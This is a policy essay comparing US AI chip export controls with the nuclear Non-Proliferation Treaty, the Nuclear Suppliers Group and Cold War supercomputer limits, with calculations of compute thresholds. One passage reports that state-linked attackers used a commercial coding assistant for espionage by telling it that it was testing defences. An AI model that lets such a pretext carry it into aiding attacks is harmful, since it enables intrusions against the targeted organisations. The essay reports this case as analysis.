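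More worrying for the disarmament pledge, the nuclear powers avoided a new commitment without having to defend their record. The parties failed to agree on the text because of a different issue, so they did not adopt its disarmament section either. The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010 still stand, but the parties have not agreed on any additions in 16 years.

### No limit on American compute

American chip rules restrict what other countries may hold and put no ceiling on compute in the United States. BIS is open about wanting an advantage. In its January 2026 rule on sales to China, it cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" and explains that the conditions on these sales are meant to keep the buyer's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. The press release for the November rule begins from the premise that the United States is the global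 leader.

The cap on sales to China rises with American purchases. If a company has shipped 400,000 of a particular chip to customers in the United States, it may send up to 200,000 to China and Macau. If American customers buy another 100,000, the limit rises by 50,000. This is roughly the opposite of an arms reduction agreement, because China can get more of a chip when the United States has more of it.

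Neither the export controls nor any other federal law caps the compute an American company may own, and the United States has not promised China or anyone else that it will set a cap. Looking for a domestic limit only in the export controls may seem unfair, since Article VI is part of a treaty that covers both classes of state. In the NPT, the nuclear powers at least accepted on paper that their advantage should be temporary.

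The US government has restrained American developers in other ways. Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration spent part of the summer restricting and selectively releasing advanced models, and that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. These measures affected who could use certain models but did not change how much compute their developers had. The government also published few rules for them, so a foreign government could not have relied on them as a promise of restraint.

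Some developers have also promised restraint. OpenAI disclosed in late November that it had paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next. Parekh (2026) points out in the newsletter post *AI* that OpenAI's proposals include no enforcement. Amodei wants a government agency with the power to stop a training run, but he would rather limit what models can do than limit compute. A limit on capabilities might improve safety more, since it targets the danger directly. But outsiders would find it harder to check than a count of chips, and it would let the United States keep adding data centres.

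### Slowing down only if China is slowed too

In late 2026, supporters of slower AI development tied American restraint more closely to restrictions on China. In a September essay, Amodei proposed that developers accept outside evaluators, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that the United States seek a wider agreement with China and other authoritarian states. He also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips" to China, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) restated the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

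Rhodium Group made the connection explicit two days later. It attributes to Anthropic and many American China hawks the view that AI may soon be able to build its successors without human help. If that is dangerous enough to justify speed limits, Rhodium reasoned, the United States can slow down only if China does too. This condition is Rhodium's reading of the argument. Anthropic itself adopted outside evaluators and the waiting period without waiting for China.

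The reasoning depends on how long the American lead is. If Chinese developers were nine months behind, American companies could pause for six months and still be three months ahead. If the lead were only four months, the same pause would put them two months behind. Denying chips to China is supposed to lengthen the lead so that American companies can pause without falling behind. Amodei says that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing the lead.

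Nothing obliges anyone to use the extra time for a pause, though. The United States could use a longer lead to get further ahead, and many people in Washington want that. Anthropic itself has urged democracies not to waste their advantage in compute. The chip controls also began in 2022, long before any leading developer proposed to slow down, so China has had four years of restrictions with no American restraint in return.

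The American lead may not last either. Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement would leave the United States with 17 times as much compute as Chinese firms in 2030 if China's chip production grows slowly, but only 5 times as much if it grows fast. Under a looser policy, the lead would be 5 times with slow growth and 3 times with fast growth. China could therefore be no further behind under strict controls with fast growth than under loose controls with slow growth. If American restraint depends on Chinese weakness, it could end because Chinese chipmaking improves in ways Washington can't prevent.

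Washington and Moscow accepted limits on their nuclear arms when they had roughly equal forces and each could see that the other was bound too. Fortune notes that some experts want a similar agreement on AI, with verification and limits on both sides. In the two-state example with severe AI risk, such an agreement would be worth more to China than chips would, because China gains 5 from its own compute but loses 6 from American compute. However, the promise would have to cover American compute, and China would have to believe it.

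The Chinese reaction suggests that slowing down while keeping export controls does not look like mutual restraint to Beijing. China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted cooperation with China while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Qi (2026) reported in the state-run *Global Times* article *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that Chinese experts thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. State media have reasons to say this whether or not it is true, but Xiang describes the proposal fairly accurately.

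Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, start from the premise that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They still want Washington to be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get China to agree to mutual limits. They treat denial as a bargaining tool that the United States could trade away, whereas on the view Rhodium describes, denial has to continue as long as the slowdown does. Only the bargaining approach gives China much reason to cooperate.

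The one small step towards reciprocity so far is a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced after a summit in September. Amodei welcomed the hotline, which can reduce the danger from an accident but does not limit either country's compute.

This argument also matters to diversion-risk countries such as Malaysia. Malaysian companies that now need licences bear part of the burden of preserving the American lead. Malaysia would benefit along with everyone else if the United States used that lead to develop AI more safely, but it has no assurance that this will happen.

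### Whether an unkept pledge is worth more than none

The record of Article VI might suggest that excluded states lose nothing when a regime has no pledge of restraint. An unkept promise can even do harm. The Article VI pledge helped persuade non-nuclear states to give up their leverage in 1995 for commitments that the nuclear powers later neglected. The nuclear powers can also cite it when others complain that the treaty is unequal.

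The pledge still produced some results that would have been less likely without it. The clearest is the test ban, which non-nuclear states had demanded for decades. They got a deadline for it as part of the 1995 extension. The NPT was only part of the reason, since the end of the Cold War had made a ban easier and several nuclear powers had already stopped testing. But France and China were still testing in 1995, and both stopped the following year.

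The pledge also gave dissatisfied states a basis for going further on disarmament without the nuclear powers. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members, and many of them cited the lack of progress under Article VI. No nuclear-armed state has joined, and the treaty has not removed any warheads. But it allows non-nuclear states to reject the nuclear powers' privileges without leaving the NPT or building a bomb, which is a safer way to express their anger than withdrawal.

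Article VI has probably been worth having, though it has been worth less than its drafters hoped. Political scientists disagree about how much it affected any country's decision to stay non-nuclear. For a state that was never going to build a bomb, even a small chance of disarmament was a gain. A state that could realistically have built one would have been unwise to give up that option for Article VI alone, but most such states also had an ally's protection or a rival's restraint.

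The most effective commitments were specific enough for others to check, such as the 1996 deadline for the test ban and the warhead limits in New START. The general promise of disarmament has achieved the least. A general promise about AI would probably achieve even less, because the technology changes much faster. Non-nuclear states could wait 25 years to see what Article VI had achieved and then bargain again, but a country that accepted a vague pledge of restraint on AI in 2026 might find within two or three years that the systems it feared already existed.

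## Giving up a weapon versus giving up an economic input

A non-nuclear-weapon state could join the NPT and still run reactors, treat cancer with radioactive isotopes and sell enriched uranium, because very few peaceful uses of nuclear technology require a bomb. But a weapons laboratory and a hospital can use the same advanced chip, so a limit on chips takes away ordinary uses along with dangerous ones. How much an excluded country loses depends on where the limits are set and whether it can rent compute or run other people's models instead.

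### How the treaty could split nuclear technology

The line between permitted and forbidden nuclear activity has a physical basis. A practical uranium bomb requires uranium that is at least 20 percent uranium-235, and most power reactors need 5 percent at most. A country can therefore generate electricity with uranium that is not enriched enough for a bomb.

The material needed for a nuclear weapon can also be measured. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity", roughly what a state would need for one bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors take samples, check seals and review camera footage to detect a loss of that size before the state could turn the material into a weapon.

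Engineers have even switched some civilian work to uranium that can't be used directly in a weapon. Hospitals carry out tens of millions of scans a year with technetium-99m, an isotope that comes from irradiated uranium. For decades the main producers used highly enriched uranium, which a thief could have put in a weapon. Most now use low-enriched uranium, which hasn't changed the scans patients get.

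The split between weapons and other nuclear technology was never complete, as the dispute over enrichment shows. The treaty also bans only explosive devices, so a state without nuclear weapons may run submarines on enriched uranium and withdraw that uranium from normal inspection while it is in use. But these problems concern only a few countries with enrichment plants, reprocessing plants or nuclear navies. A state that buys its fuel abroad and sends its doctors for training can stay well away from weapons technology without giving up anything it wants.

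### One chip, many uses

A data centre in Johor could analyse hospital scans in the morning and help design a missile in the afternoon, with no visible change inside the building. The chips would only have to run a different program, whereas uranium has to be enriched further or leave the site before it becomes dangerous.

BIS therefore bases its controls mainly on processing power, quantity, location and customer. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the main control covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and some less powerful ones.

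The November 2026 rule does have one exemption based on use, for recommender systems, which BIS says "do not pose the same national security threat". But the rule relies on data centres to investigate their customers, and a customer who rents chips for a recommender system can use them for something else. To enforce a use-based limit like this the way the IAEA does for uranium, someone would have to see what the chips were computing, which most companies regard as a trade secret.

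Quantity is a more promising substitute for use as a basis for controls, because training the most advanced models takes an unusual concentration of chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with uranium enrichment because both involve a large, visible plant that uses a scarce input governments can count. A rule could leave small clusters alone and control only the large ones. Whether the existing thresholds do this can be calculated.

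### How many chips the thresholds allow

In full, the formula for a chip's TPP is

TPP = 2 × *M* × *L*

where *M* is the number of multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, in trillions, and *L* is the bit length of its numbers. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. If a chip can handle several lengths, the one with the highest result counts.

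An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The result is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip does half as many operations on them. The H200 has the same processor with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also the same, as Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* confirms.

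The November 2026 rule's threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. The AI Diffusion Rule's country cap of about 790 million TPP was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s.

It takes far fewer of the newer chips to reach these limits. Nvidia's B300, its flagship of 2025, performs about 15,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, for a TPP of 60,000. Its successor, the Rubin R200, should perform about 33,300 trillion, for a TPP of about 133,000, according to figures that the research firm SemiAnalysis published in *The Rubin CPX* before the launch. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (2026), Ibarra, Shan and Nishball described Rubin systems as still in early testing in July, so the B300 is probably the fairer standard for a data centre running today.

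| Limit | TPP | H100s | B300s | Rubin R200s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply to Chinese and other embargoed companies before a licence is needed (November 2026 rule) | 12 million | 760 | 200 | 90 |
| Yearly purchases by one customer without a licence (AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 450 | 200 |
| Middle-tier country cap, 2025–2027 (AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced) | 790 million | 50,000 | 13,200 | 5,900 |

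The fall from 760 chips to 200 overstates how much chips have improved. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) explains that shorter numbers make calculations faster but less accurate, and that most AI training probably did not yet use 4-bit arithmetic at the end of 2025. A B300 does only a third as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 4-bit numbers. So 200 B300s do about a third less 8-bit work than 760 H100s, although both clusters are exactly at the threshold. If chipmakers keep improving short-number arithmetic fastest, the limit will get tighter for anyone who needs longer numbers, even if BIS does not change the rule.

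A cluster at the threshold is useful but far too small to train a leading model. Running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, a respectable rate for training, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take this cluster just over two years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do it in six days.

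According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), frontier AI in 2026 relies on clusters of about 100,000 chips, which cost $3 billion to $5 billion each. At that price per chip, the threshold cluster costs $23 million to $38 million, which many medium-sized companies could afford.

Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. The open model Kimi K3 needs about ten H200s to hold its weights, so 760 H200s could run up to 75 copies, each answering many users at once. BIS justifies the rule by saying that this level of computing power can be used for "training or running" advanced models, and the justification is stronger for running them. A Chinese company could also use such a cluster to adapt existing models or test ideas for larger ones.

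So a threshold this low separates small users from medium-sized ones, not frontier training from ordinary business. A much higher threshold would spare more businesses, but it still wouldn't separate a training run from a popular commercial service, because answering millions of people every day takes as many chips as training the model did. The Semiconductor Industry Association similarly complained that the AI Diffusion Rule caught mainstream computing products "regardless of use case or cluster size". That was an exaggeration, because the rule included the exemption in the middle row of the table. Export Compliance Daily reports that BIS set the exemption at volumes it thought posed no significant security risk.

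### Three differences between AI and nuclear technology

The lack of a clean split between weapon and economic input is one reason to doubt that nuclear history is any guide to AI. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI differs from nuclear technology in how widely it applies, how easily governments can keep others from getting it, and how its strategic value grows.

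Horowitz and Kahn are clearly right that AI has a broader range of uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and a country that gave it up could burn gas or build solar farms instead. AI has uses in almost every industry, and Horowitz and Kahn expected most of them to be commercial. They were also unsure whether AI would help people build weapons of mass destruction.

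The evidence of harm has grown since they wrote, at least for cyberattacks, but it also supports their point about breadth. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used AI to spy on about thirty organisations, and that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the attackers used a commercial coding assistant and told it that it was testing defences. No export control could have kept that capability from spies while leaving it available to software companies, because both used the same product.

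The second difference Horowitz and Kahn draw, excludability, is more doubtful. They see no real equivalent in AI to plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which a bomb needs and few countries can make. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, other countries may learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

Belfield had made the opposite case nine months earlier. Many steps in making an advanced chip depend on one to three companies, while each of the goods on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Only about 1 in 400,000 chips is controlled. On this view, AI is easier for a government to restrict than nuclear technology, because it can leave nearly all of the electronics industry alone.

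The evidence since then partly supports each side. Chip production is still highly concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Finished chips are much harder to control. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China, which is very roughly a million chips at the power use Woodward and Rogoyski give for a frontier cluster. It would be an international emergency if a country lost track of a similar share of its plutonium.

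The figure of 1 in 400,000 is also a poor guide to what the controls cost, because the few chips they cover are very valuable. The world's chipmakers sell roughly a trillion chips a year at an average price of about 60 cents, and most go into products such as cars, phones and washing machines. If one chip in 400,000 sells for $30,000, those chips account for about a tenth of the industry's revenue.

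The concentration of chip supply also hurts the excluded states. A buyer refused a nuclear component by one manufacturer may have dozens of others to ask, but a buyer refused an advanced chip has almost no other suppliers. So the better the controls work, as Belfield argues they can, the more an excluded country stands to lose from them.

The third difference matters most to whether states could bargain over compute. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude bomb changes how rivals treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI's value instead rises gradually with its performance, though they allow that a future superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage.

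When a technology's value is all or nothing, a treaty can name one forbidden act and everyone can recognise a breach. When the value grows gradually, there is no such act to name. The 761st chip is worth about as much as the 760th, so a country at its limit always has a reason to want one more, and a small violation looks too trivial to punish. But gradual value can also make limits easier to live with. Half a bomb is useless, but a country with 50,000 chips and no right to more could still do most of what it wanted, at least for a few years.

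### What it costs to go without compute

Most countries have little advanced compute. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked models. A 2024 survey by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) summarises, found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres and only 30 of those offered AI chips. The survey divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips for running models, and a "Compute Desert" with none.

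Export controls explain only part of the inequality in these figures. In 2024 exporters needed a licence to ship advanced chips to Central Asia and much of the Middle East, but not to most of Africa or Latin America. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, offers a broader explanation. It models trade in compute among 85 countries to find out whether those with cheap energy could earn money by running data centres for foreign customers.

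In the model, each country's cost of producing compute depends on hardware, electricity and buildings. Selling it abroad adds costs, because distant customers get slower responses and may not trust a foreign government with their data. Hardware makes up about 90 percent of the cost of a unit of compute and sells at world prices, so halving everything else would save only about 5 percent. Production costs therefore differ by only 12 to 20 percent between countries, and modest problems with regulation, finance or trust cancel the advantage of cheap power. When Lokshin added distrust between governments to the model, developing countries lost nearly all their potential sales to rich countries.

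The cheapest producer in the model, Kyrgyzstan, has only 5 megawatts of data centres and almost no foreign investment in them. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract the most investment among developing countries, although their costs are middling. Two of these three have needed licences for advanced chips since November 2026. Lokshin's model does not include export licences, but a buyer signing a long contract would presumably prefer a country that can be sure of its next shipment of chips. Licence requirements could therefore do the most damage in developing countries that had begun to attract investment.

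They would also limit the scale of any success. Armenia is installing 50,000 AI chips as part of a $4 billion project. If the chips were no more powerful than H100s, they would have used up the AI Diffusion Rule's entire basic country quota.

Economists have yet to produce a good estimate of how much countries lose economically when they are denied AI chips. The only figure in circulation is SemiAnalysis's count of $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November 2026 rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This measures sales lost or postponed by cloud companies, some of which may be American. It leaves out what the customers would have done with the compute, and some of them will rent elsewhere. A proper estimate would have to compare a restricted country with a similar unrestricted one over several years, but the controls on the five newest countries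 are less than three weeks old.

### Renting chips and downloading models

A defender of the controls can reply that people can benefit from using AI without owning chips, just as a country can benefit from air travel without its own aircraft factory. The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) makes a similar point about money, arguing that poor governments can't afford expensive AI industries but can still help businesses use AI.

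Renting may even be cheaper. Lokshin estimates that a local operator in a developing country, paying ten percentage points more for capital than a large Western cloud company, has extra costs of about $0.29 per chip per hour. For 760 chips running all year, that is $1.9 million. A Malaysian hospital might well save money by renting from an American data centre in Johor, which the November 2026 rule allows.

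Open-weight models add a second route. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a government can adapt one to its own language for less than $10 million, and that enough domestic capacity to run such models for sensitive public services would cost tens or low hundreds of millions. They also cite research finding that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A country that accepts being a year or two behind can therefore have a lot of AI for little money.

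This reply is largely convincing for a hospital or a tax office, but less so for tasks where lagging behind the best models is dangerous. In July 2026, British and American government evaluators tested Kimi K3 on 41 recent flaws in browser software, and it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. A bank defending itself with last year's open model could face attackers with a much better one.

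Renting also lets the owner's government cut off the customer's access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company had no quick way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Foreign customers regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July. Businesses in allied countries had lost it without warning or compensation, and the French president said Europe could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

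The interruption lasted less than three weeks and Washington has not repeated it, so its importance is easy to overstate, but it did show that American officials could do this and that being an ally gave no protection. Downloaded models are safer, as long as the country has its own chips to run them on. A Malaysian company would again need a licence to get those chips, though a Kenyan one would not.

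Renting is therefore a much better substitute for some excluded states than for others. It is worst for China, because the November 2026 rule was written to stop Chinese companies from renting on a large scale. Malaysia and Thailand can rent as much as they like, but they mainly lose the income from owning data centres and control over services that their economies may come to depend on. A country too poor to buy chips may get nearly everything it could have had anyway from renting and open models.

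## Nuclear export controls that came without a bargain

The NPT may be the wrong comparison for chip controls. Chip controls are export rules, and nuclear exporters have long had their own export rules, which they wrote among themselves and which promised buyers nothing. If excluded states have lived with those rules for half a century, chip controls could also last without a bargain. This objection is serious because it is largely right about the history.

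### From secret meetings to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The first group of nuclear suppliers grew out of the NPT. Article III bans exporting specially designed nuclear equipment without safeguards but does not specify which equipment counts. From 1971, fifteen exporting states met in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to draw up a list. The group, known as the Zangger Committee, called it the "trigger list" because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) covers the list's history.

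India's nuclear test in May 1974 convinced Washington that this was not enough. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) traces the next group to a July discussion between Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff. They wanted rules that would also cover exporters outside the treaty, above all France, which considered the NPT discriminatory. An American official told the British that the Zangger Committee's link to the NPT had made it unacceptable to France, so the new group was kept separate from the treaty.

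The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan began meeting in London in 1975. They tried to keep the talks secret, but details leaked to the press. They discussed admitting customer countries, possibly including India and Pakistan, but reached no decision. When the IAEA published their guidelines in February 1978, fifteen governments had signed up, none of them from the developing world. This group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 members.

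France's participation made the group possible but weakened its rules. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the guidelines as a lowest common denominator. Britain, Canada and the United States had wanted to sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all their nuclear activities. France refused, and the 1978 guidelines left this condition out.

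### How the guidelines work

Suppose an Egyptian utility orders reactor pumps from a German manufacturer, which applies to the German government for an export licence. Under the NSG guidelines, Germany should first get formal assurances from the Egyptian government that it will not use the pumps for nuclear explosives, that safeguards will apply, that it will protect the plant against theft, and that any later recipient will give the same assurances. German officials then decide under German law. The NSG does not vote on licences, and its guidelines are not legally binding.

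The members agreed on much stricter rules in 1992, after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. They made full-scope safeguards a condition of new trigger-list exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. They also added a second list of dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. If one member refuses to sell such an item, it tells the others, and they consult it before approving the same sale. Since 1994 a supplier has also had to be satisfied that a sale will not contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer has joined the NPT.

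Most NSG members import nuclear goods, and the group's guidelines require them to give the same assurances as outsiders. The November 2026 chip rule, by contrast, exempts American-owned companies from the licence requirement for the five newly listed countries. A buyer of nuclear goods also knows the main condition in advance and can meet it by accepting IAEA inspection, while Malaysia has no equivalent inspection to accept for chips.

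The NSG says, in an account reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, that suppliers have refused few NPT parties and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. The suppliers are assessing their own conduct, and their claim leaves out sales that companies never attempted because they expected a refusal. Still, the exclusion they describe is narrower than a licence requirement covering a whole country.

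### Taking back what Article IV had given

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines call for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, so developing countries complained that suppliers were withdrawing the exchange of technology that Article IV had promised them. The NSG acknowledges the complaint that it set conditions for other states without their participation, but denies trying to deprive anyone of nuclear technology.

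Before 1992, the rules also gave states a perverse reason to stay outside the treaty. A non-member could often buy a reactor by accepting inspection of that reactor alone, while an NPT member had to accept inspection of all its nuclear material. At the IAEA's 1987 General Conference, one delegate protested that the more developing countries fulfilled obligations such as those of the NPT, the less they benefited from nuclear energy.

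This resentment damaged the supplier group. French officials warned their British counterparts that another meeting would revive the feeling that suppliers were ganging up on everyone else, and the full group did not meet between September 1977 and March 1991. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, electrical devices that can power enrichment centrifuges, but without group meetings it had to ask other governments one by one to stop selling them. Stewart mostly blames the gap on France's refusal to require full-scope safeguards, so developing countries' anger was only part of the cause. Their anger still weakens the claim that excluded states simply put up with supplier controls.

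They came closer to accepting the controls in the 1990s. A committee of the 1990 Review Conference recommended full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply, and in 1995 the NPT's parties endorsed the condition for new supply arrangements. Most parties could easily agree because they already had full-scope safeguards, so the rule required nothing new of them and removed an advantage that non-members had enjoyed.

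### New conditions on old agreements

Without waiting for other suppliers, the U.S. Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states in the *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978*. The act also tightened the terms for new cooperation agreements and required the president to "initiate a program immediately" to renegotiate those already in force, an instruction that remains in the U.S. Code under *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation*.

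India had the most reason to object. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States supplied fuel for an American-built power station at Tarapur, near Bombay. India refused full-scope safeguards and argued that the United States would breach the agreement if it cut off the fuel. The United States approved some shipments after long arguments, and France took over the supply in 1982.

The Act angered even close allies. GAO's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act Of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981), a review by Congress's auditing office, found far more hostility abroad than American officials had expected. Major nations called the Act's conditions "unilateral" and "retroactive" and said they weakened the NPT by demanding more than the treaty did. West Germany and Japan, both NPT members, objected to American control over reprocessing. Brazil, then outside the treaty, saw the policy as keeping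 the South dependent on the North.

In return, the act did promise a reliable supply of fuel to countries with good non-proliferation policies, and help for developing countries with solar power and other alternatives to nuclear energy. Three years later, GAO found that the fuel assurances either were a weak incentive or had not materialised. Congress had appropriated no money for the energy programme, and officials thought it duplicated other aid programmes.

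The 1978 act is the closest nuclear precedent for the November 2026 rule's treatment of data centres that already had Chinese customers. In both cases, the United States changed the terms after foreigners had invested under the old ones. The act also supports the objection, because twelve more states ratified the NPT in the three years after it passed. GAO could not say whether American policy had helped or hindered these ratifications, but the harsher export terms evidently did not stop states from joining.

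Countries that disliked the American terms could also approach West Germany or France. American companies supplied only four of the twelve power reactors sold worldwide in those three years, though price and the rise of foreign competitors also contributed to that low share. Buyers of advanced AI chips largely lack alternative suppliers.

### The failed attempt to guarantee supply

Developing countries then tried to get the missing promise through the IAEA. In 1980 its board set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply, in which importers and exporters were to agree on principles for nuclear trade. According to the United Nations record, Austria welcomed the committee at the General Assembly that autumn, just after a review conference had failed to agree on a final document.

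Importers and exporters disagreed mainly over who could change the terms of a sale after signing. Importers wanted protection from new conditions like those in the 1978 act. Exporters wanted to be able to respond to new dangers, as they had after India's test. Both positions were reasonable, but neither group could impose its view because, according to the United Nations, the committee had agreed to make every effort to decide by consensus. The United States had a reputation as a "lukewarm" participant.

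The committee stopped work in 1987 without agreed principles. A UN conference on peaceful nuclear cooperation in Geneva the same year also failed. So even with Article IV in force, importers could not turn its general duty to help into a promise that a particular supplier would keep selling.

### India gets the benefits without joining

The 1992 rule shut India out of most new nuclear trade because India would not accept inspection of its military sites. India tested more weapons in 1998, but by 2005 the United States wanted it as a strategic partner. That year, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to seek an exception to the rule.

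The *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008), which the group's 45 members approved on 6 September 2008, allows them to sell nuclear goods to India for use in inspected civilian facilities. India had promised to separate its civilian and military plants, give inspectors wider access to the civilian ones, continue its moratorium on testing and follow the NSG's export rules. India did not have to give up its weapons or stop making more. The Embassy of India (2008) welcomed what it called a "clean waiver" that would let the country resume full civil nuclear cooperation.

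WILPF, an international women's peace organisation, said that Washington had used strong-arm pressure on six governments that opposed the exemption, and that the exemption violated the NPT. The legal claim is doubtful, since Article III requires safeguards only on the material involved in a sale. But the exemption contradicted the parties' 1995 agreement that new buyers should accept full-scope safeguards and a legally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons, neither of which India had accepted.

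India is still not a member of the NSG. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that members have turned down both India and Pakistan because neither belongs to the NPT. But India's exemption gave it most of the access to nuclear trade that Brazil and South Africa had to join the treaty to get. Pakistan, which had less support in Washington and whose weapons programme had a worse export record, got no such exemption. For a diversion-risk country, importance to the United States may likewise do more for its access to chips than compliance with the rules.

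### A treaty for critics to cite

Someone who thinks the NPT bargain mattered can answer that the treaty helped supplier controls survive. Suppliers could present their rules as carrying out Article III, and critics could appeal to Article IV when the rules went too far.

British officials believed something like this at the time. When they proposed controls on centrifuge parts in 1981, they chose the Zangger Committee over the NSG. They reasoned that because the committee's authority came from the NPT, developing countries could less easily criticize it as a club of nuclear haves. Their other reasons included the committee's wider membership and a wish to put pressure on Switzerland.

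Critics also won some concessions by citing the treaty. The 1995 conference called for more openness about nuclear export controls, and the NSG responded with public seminars from 1997 and a website in 2002. The 2000 conference asked suppliers to ensure that their guidelines "do not hamper" peaceful nuclear development. The group still accepts that standard, at least in words. In *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, delivered at the 2026 Review Conference on behalf of the Argentine chair, Tropepi (2026) defended the group as contributing to the right to peaceful uses.

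These were modest gains, and the Indian exemption shows that the treaty did not protect critics when it mattered most. The treaty may even have made the grievance worse, because developing countries could accuse suppliers of taking something back only because Article IV had promised it. Most NPT members may have tolerated the rules simply because they had no plans to enrich uranium and lost little.

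### Supercomputers for India and Israel

American limits on supercomputer exports allow a partial test of this reply, because no treaty promised any country access to such machines. The limits began as a Cold War measure against the Soviet bloc, but they also served nuclear policy. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* explains that commercial machines could simulate nuclear weapon tests and support military command.

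In the mid-1980s India asked to buy an X-MP/24, a two-processor supercomputer from the American company Cray, partly to forecast the monsoon. The US government thought it too powerful. In October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi visited the United States, India settled for a less sophisticated model, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The machine went to a weather centre in New Delhi. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it stayed under direct American security until 1994. Meanwhile India set up its own supercomputer programme, which produced its first machine in 1991.

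Israel, also outside the NPT, wanted a Cray supercomputer for its universities. The Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers* describes how the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the arms control agency first opposed the sale, while the Commerce and State Departments supported it. The company argued that weapons designers would not risk running secret work on an open network. An American official replied that safeguards were impossible when so many people had access. The Energy Department eventually backed the Cray sale but opposed smaller computers for individual universities, where it thought weapons work would be harder to detect. BIS now faces a similar problem with rented chips.

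In 1995 the Clinton administration replaced much of this case-by-case bargaining with four tiers of countries, almost thirty years before the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three. The new rules took effect in January 1996 and measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

| Tier | Examples | Main limit in the late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan | Few restrictions |
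| 2 | South America, South Korea, Southeast Asia | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | India, Pakistan, China, Russia, all of the Middle East | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military or proliferation-related ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Almost total ban |

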